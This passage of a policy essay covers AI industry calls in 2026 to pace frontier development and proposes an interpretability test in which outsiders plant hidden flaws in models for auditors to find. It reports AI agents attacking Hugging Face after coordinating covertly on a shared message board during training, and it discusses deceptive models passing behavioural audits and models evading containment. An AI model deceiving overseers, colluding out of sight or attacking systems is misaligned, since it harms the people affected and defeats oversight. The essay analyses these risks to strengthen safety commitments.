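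Anthropic didn't give a similar comparison for interpretability. It pointed to the interpretability evidence in its recent system cards but didn't say whether that evidence added anything to behavioural tests. It did say that its results met "the test we set" for the goal on finding jailbreaks, which it removed from the roadmap on the same day. Its archive marks that goal "Completed" and the constitution goal "Retired".

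Anthropic may have met the criterion. Suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's recognition that it was being tested during its assessment could count as meaningful signal, and so could the J-lens experiment on blackmail. But Anthropic did not make this argument when it retired the goal.

Anthropic said it was retiring the goal "in its current form" to spend more time considering which goals were most effective for alignment, and that it would publish more about its thinking. It also says on the roadmap that it will try to avoid making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". Its explanation does not suggest that this happened, but does not rule it out. Anthropic gave a more specific reason in May, when it postponed part of a security goal from 15 May to 30 September. It said it had moved staff and other resources to a different security goal that it expected to do more good.

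Retiring the goal lowers the public standard for now, because the roadmap has no dated goal under its alignment heading. The change may turn out to be an improvement if a better goal replaces the old one. Anthropic's 2027 goal is separate and not yet due, so the retirement is not evidence of whether Anthropic will reach it.

Also on 19 October, Anthropic added a goal to publish proposals by 15 January 2027 for how governments could target the pace of AI development, or explain why it decided not to. It wrote that its existing policy proposals focused on stopping dangerous systems from being deployed, and that the pace of development itself could become an important risk.

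### The turn to pacing

Anthropic's interest in speed followed several months of public argument about pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of AI capabilities without stopping it. In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). The signatories wanted to make a slowdown possible but did not ask for one immediately.

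The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents made the idea more urgent. According to thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI discovered only after the attack that its models had been able to use a shared message board during months of training. He writes that many people became far more alarmed about both the models and the companies' supervision of them as they learned more.

Amodei's position changed considerably during the year. In January, he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi read it as essentially affirming Amodei's commitment to racing, because Amodei wrote that others would go ahead regardless. By September, Amodei was telling an interviewer that AI's growth was a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026).

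In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that developers had to improve their models more slowly, though progress would "still seem fast". He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He thought that a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage, and that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

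Interpretability had a smaller role than in Amodei's 2025 essay. Ball lists it as one of four areas that Amodei thought would benefit from more time. The others were alignment, better tests, and operational excellence, which includes monitoring models and keeping faults out of their training. According to *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026), Amodei wrote that interpretability methods do not always give a clear answer, but estimated that a focused effort could greatly improve them in one to two years.

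Counted from September 2026, that period ends between September 2027 and September 2028. It overlaps with the 2027 goal, but a tool could improve greatly without reliably detecting most problems. For example, a tool that went from catching 10 per cent of flaws to catching 40 per cent would still miss most of them. Vonk's summary of the estimate shows that Amodei remained hopeful about the research, but does not show that he still expected to reach the goal on time.

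In November, Amodei still called for slowing down but continued to reject a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expected great benefits from the technology, and he believed people could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei explained neither why he believed AI could be built safely nor how he would find out if he was wrong. This omission is a serious problem for the conditional version, because a promise to stop offers little protection if the developer has no reliable way to tell when it should stop.

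### How other laboratories responded

Other company leaders quickly supported the September essay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. He also promised to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic had. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Alberto reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

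Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan, and that Musk did not propose any specific policy. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports a later comment from Musk that research was unlikely to slow but companies could choose not to release new capabilities. Withholding releases would not give interpretability researchers more time if companies kept using the unreleased models to build stronger ones.

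OpenAI later made a more concrete proposal. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, in November it published figures on how the perplexity of its models had improved during pretraining, asked other companies to do the same, and suggested using perplexity as a measure of pace. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −log *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Developers could agree on how fast the figure should fall.

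This would make pacing easier to check if everyone measured perplexity on the same text. But perplexity would miss capabilities that developers add after pretraining, for instance through reinforcement learning. It also measures only one side of the comparison that the conditional version needs, since two developers could slow down equally on this measure even if only one of them learned anything about its models.

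### Whether this is the slowdown the argument required

Amodei's concern about speed is close to the conditional version. He wrote that AI building its own successors "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". By this reasoning, a developer has to slow down when capability speeds up, even if interpretability research is on schedule.

But the slowdown he proposed differs from the conditional version in other ways. It would last only as long as America's lead over China allows, even if researchers need more time. If they needed three years and the lead allowed nine months, his plan would give them nine months, while the conditional version would require all three years. He also does not name a level of understanding at which developers could speed up again, or one below which they would have to slow down further.

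The timing suggests that other events prompted the call. In April 2025, Amodei already knew that AI was ahead of interpretability and feared that interpretability would not catch up in time, yet he did not call for a general slowdown. By September 2026, AI was developing faster and there was more evidence of dangerous behaviour. He would probably have called for pacing even if interpretability had been on schedule. Better interpretability tools might have weakened the case for a slowdown, but the Hugging Face attack also exposed security and supervision failures that they would not have fixed.

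Critics suggest less flattering explanations. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) notes that the September essay appeared days after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and told the media that leading companies were developing AI irresponsibly fast. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that applied to everyone could help preserve its position. ynet's *מנכ"ל אנתרופיק* adds that a leading company may gain from rules that make it more expensive for others to catch up.

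These motives could explain why Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, but he could still be right about the danger. They are a weaker explanation for burdens that Anthropic bears alone. Karpf mainly asks whether an industry with so much to gain should be allowed to set its own pace, and that question applies even if Amodei is sincere.

Amodei has changed his justification as well as his policy. In 2025, he hoped that interpretability would mature in time and that export controls might provide a little more time. In 2026, he argues that careful companies can make AI safe through many kinds of work if the industry gives them longer to do it. The new argument depends less on interpretability, because progress elsewhere could make up for a disappointing result there. For the same reason, a missed interpretability goal would now put less pressure on Anthropic to stop scaling.

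### Whether development slowed

By 4 December 2026, development showed little sign of slowing. In September, ynet noted that Amodei had not named any launch that Anthropic would delay and that the company was still releasing models quickly. Anthropic released several more that autumn. By late November, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and early reactions to Google's new Gemini Neon were very positive, according to thezvi.

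Release dates are weak evidence of how fast companies are training models, because a company can train a model months before selling it, or never sell it. A slowdown in training might therefore take several months to affect the products on sale. Vonk points out that the public does not see the models that cause the most concern. The model that led the Hugging Face attack, for example, was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

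Spending is also hard to interpret. In thezvi's account of an exchange with Amodei, Nathan Calvin cited Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its in-house chip design team and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. The computing power could also serve customers or safety researchers. But if developers get much more of it, they will need firmer limits on how much they use to make the next model more capable.

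The clearest slowdown at Anthropic is the delay of at least six weeks to pretraining its next model. METR had found in October that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Even if the company had made no progress for six weeks and kept up that pace for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still have advanced about 1.8 times as fast as before (2 × 46 ÷ 52). It would have to make no progress for half the year to return to the old pace. A pretraining delay also slows progress less than a complete stop would, because researchers can keep improving existing models and designing the next ones.

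METR's measurements predate the delay, so they cannot show its effect. The postponed model was not due to start training until January 2027, and the public may not see it for months after that. No one can fairly judge the pace until then, but the companies' announced actions were too small to return it to what it was before AI began speeding up their research.

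## Commitments that would tie scaling to understanding

If a developer can end a slowdown whenever it is satisfied, outsiders cannot hold it to anything. A binding condition needs a test that others can repeat, a threshold for passing, a date for the result, a judge who gains nothing from a pass, and a consequence that the developer has stated in advance. Without the last two, the developer could grade its own work, or fail the test and continue scaling.

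Anthropic's 2027 goal has an ambiguous date and a partial threshold, the word "most". It lacks a defined test, an outside judge and a consequence for missing it. That is normal for a research target, since scientists rarely promise to stop work if a project runs late, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the goal to justify training a more capable model.

### What would make Anthropic stop

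Amodei's November statement that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed people could build AI safely has a consequence but no test.

Hardly any observation could refute a belief about what is possible. If a scan finds deception, the company can fix the model and say that its methods work. If interpretability disappoints, another method might succeed. Amodei argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, so even a serious accident might show only that somebody was careless.

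Anthropic could test a narrower belief, that it can build its next model safely with the methods it has now. It would have evidence against this if, for example, its tools found a smaller share of planted flaws in each new generation of models, or a deceptive tendency kept returning after training had apparently removed it. Anthropic could say today which of these observations would make it stop, and for how long.

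The statement also leaves the decision with Anthropic, which became a listed company 11 days before Amodei published the statement. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the company's prospectus says that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". In 2023, Anthropic wanted developers to assume that a pessimistic scenario might be true until they had enough evidence against it. The 2026 statement reverses the burden of proof, since Anthropic will continue until something changes its mind.

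Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run comes closer to an effective condition on scaling. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it has not reached the standard it wants by January. But Anthropic alone sets that standard and decides whether it has been met.

OpenAI's release of Astra shows why it matters who decides whether to release a model. According to 80,000 Hours, the outside testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under a rule that required evidence of safety, the same finding would have blocked the release.

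### Proposals that make understanding a condition

The most direct proposal is *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, a 2023 post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger worried that a deceptive model could pass tests of its behaviour, so he wanted evaluators to also check how well the developer understood its model. The developer could use interpretability or any other method that worked. The difficulty is designing a test of understanding that a developer cannot pass with an explanation that is merely plausible.

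Such a rule could take the form of an if-then commitment. In most existing commitments of this kind, developers promise security or filters against misuse if a model reaches a certain capability. A developer could instead promise to reach a certain level of understanding of the model or stop scaling.

In November 2026, OpenAI came close to proposing such a commitment for the whole industry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits that developers would not cross until people's "ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" reached a concrete milestone. He thought that AI could produce a rapid succession of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring were unlikely to progress fast enough to allow the full acceleration.

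Pachocki would define the limits partly by log-perplexity, the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of text prediction that OpenAI had begun to publish. On OpenAI's main test set, its own internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He also expects the main current methods of alignment auditing to get worse.

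His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that he did not say how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, which is narrower than understanding. A monitor might catch a model planning an attack without anyone knowing what led it to do so.

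Pachocki also wants developers to agree, by the time anyone first uses more capable models, on how to evaluate them and look for weaknesses in their safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If first use includes use inside the company, this commitment goes further than a check before public release, but the developer will already have trained the model. A safety case for training would have to come earlier and rest on what researchers know about the previous model and a forecast of how the next one will differ.

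### Proposals that regulate process or speed

Amodei's proposals have moved from deployment towards development. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that qualified outsiders test powerful models for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and that the government be able to block deployment. His November outline extends risk assessments to training and internal use. According to Tech Trenches, a government agency would also set capability thresholds and could block models that crossed them without matching safeguards. NTV reports that this power would cover training as well as use.

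The agency could use its power to block training to enforce a requirement that developers understand their models, if it chose to set one. Requiring "matching safeguards" does not by itself require understanding, because a developer might satisfy the agency with better filters and stronger security for a model that nobody understands.

The embedded evaluators in the same outline could serve as the independent judge. According to Engadget's *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*, they are meant to check compliance with safety standards, assess whether training fits the aim of slowing down, and report incidents. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to employees' since mid-October. thezvi says the laboratories have not given evaluators everything that employees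 can see, partly to protect intellectual property. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators, including who pays them and how to protect their independence. Anthropic will need to specify in the proposal whether evaluators can stop a training run or only report on it.

Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successors, and he compares this speed limit to the control rod that slows a nuclear reactor. Regulators could extend the wait, according to the Greek business newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that developers might agree on how much frontier capability could grow each year.

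A fixed wait is just as long for a well-understood model as for an opaque one. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, thinks the proposed waits are too short to stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A regulator with the power to extend the wait could solve both problems by keeping it in force until the developer passed a test of how well it understood the model.

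| Proposal | What a developer needs before it can go further | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding-based evaluations | Enough understanding of its model | An agreed test and threshold |
| OpenAI's capability limits | A milestone in understanding or monitoring | The milestone, the judge and the penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing, unless they can stop a run | A test, a threshold and a consequence |
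| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days | A test of the model or the developer |
| Power to block training | Safeguards that match the model's capability | The thresholds, and any requirement to understand the model |

### An example commitment

A developer could fill these gaps by committing to pass a test on its most capable existing model before it trains a model more than one step beyond the last one approved. The one-step limit is illustrative.

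- One step is a fall of 0.04 in log-perplexity on a shared set of texts, or six months' progress on a fixed set of benchmarks at the pace of 2024 and 2025, whichever comes first.
- Outsiders make 200 copies of the model. They plant a different hidden flaw in each of 100 copies, using only flaws that a behavioural audit has missed, and give the other 100 harmless extra training.
- The developer's auditors have 30 days and may name one flaw per copy. For the first step, they must correctly identify at least 59 of the 100 flaws and wrongly flag no more than 10 of the other copies. For each later step, they must identify at least 96.
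- An outside body that the developer neither chooses nor pays keeps the answers and publishes every result before training begins. A pass expires after six months.
- A developer that fails does not train beyond the step or use its best model for capability research. It can still sell its existing models and do safety research, and it can try again with new flaws after 60 days.

The two ways of measuring a step cover different kinds of progress. A fall of 0.04 is half the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But thezvi points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. The benchmarks would measure that progress. If a developer made progress in three months that once took six, it would face the test about four times a year.

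A method must score at least 59 to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that it catches more than half of such flaws, and at least 96 to show that it catches more than 90 per cent. The outside body would have to raise the threshold after each failure, because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. A method that catches exactly half has about a 4 per cent chance of scoring 59 or more on one attempt, but about a 24 per cent chance of doing so at least once in six attempts in a year.

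Using only flaws that behavioural tests miss takes more work. If the behavioural audit catches 58 per cent of flaws, the success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*, outsiders have to plant about 240 to get 100 that it misses. But the test then measures what a developer can learn from more than the model's ordinary behaviour, which is the main reason for wanting interpretability as a safeguard.

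On the published evidence, a developer that adopted this commitment in December 2026 would probably fail and have to stop, since agents with white-box tools averaged less than 50 per cent in the easier conditions of *AuditBench*. A developer that expects reliable detection in 2027 could sign now and let the commitment take effect at the end of that year. If it refused, outsiders would learn something about how much it trusts its own forecast.

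### Objections to the example

Developers could raise their scores without getting better at finding natural flaws, because an audit team that had seen several rounds of planted flaws might learn the habits of the people who planted them. The outside body can reduce this problem by changing the planters and their methods each time, and by paying outsiders more for flaws that the auditors miss. Whenever someone discovers a natural flaw in an approved model, the evaluators should also run the developer's tools on that model and publish whether they would have found the flaw. If the tools find 96 per cent of planted flaws but few natural ones, the approval should lapse.

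The thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary, because nothing important changes between 58 correct answers and 59. But without a number, the developer decides what is good enough when the next model is ready to train, which is when it has the most to lose by stopping. A developer can derive a threshold from the risk it is willing to accept. In the earlier example, a clean result from a scan that catches half of all flaws lowered a 10 per cent risk to about 5.5 per cent. If the next model has a 20 per cent chance of a flaw, the scan must catch about 78 per cent of flaws to leave the same risk, so the threshold has to rise as models become riskier. The developer can correct a bad threshold later, provided the change applies only to models it has not yet begun to plan.

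Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model might pose, and that approving models case by case could give unsafe work "a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports. The example reduces this danger but can't remove it by making a pass permission for only one step. A pass would show only that the developer finds the kinds of flaws people know how to plant, so regulators would still need the power to stop a developer that had passed.

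One company's promise would not bind its rivals. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. A company could respond by limiting its commitment, promising to stop for up to three months after a failure, and for longer only if the law or an agreement also stopped its rivals. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that a leading developer can withstand a short stop. A time limit weakens the condition, since a developer that still did not understand its models after three months could go ahead.

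Only a law could remove that weakness, and Amodei has promised to make advocating for one a top priority. His critics doubt that he will. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI wrote on X that Anthropic had used its influence to support only one federal bill. Common Dreams describes that bill as an industry draft from October that would limit the government's power to block models. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A failed detection test would not meet that standard, because a developer's inability to find hidden flaws doesn't show that any particular harm is imminent. Lawmakers could find out where Anthropic stands by writing the test into a bill and asking the company to support it.

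The last objection is that interpretability may be the wrong safeguard to require. If Nanda is right that interpretability will not become highly reliable without major breakthroughs, a rule requiring it could hold back developers with a better way to keep models safe. The example therefore follows Hubinger in requiring a result and leaving the method open, so a developer could pass by finding hidden flaws through studying training data or inventing better interviews.

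Some developers may still prefer containment, which means restricting and monitoring a model so closely that it can do little harm even if it is deceptive. They should have to prove that containment works with a different test, in which outsiders train a model to get past the restrictions and the developer has to stop it. A strong result might justify using that model under those restrictions, but before training a more capable model, the developer should also have to show that the restrictions would hold against it.
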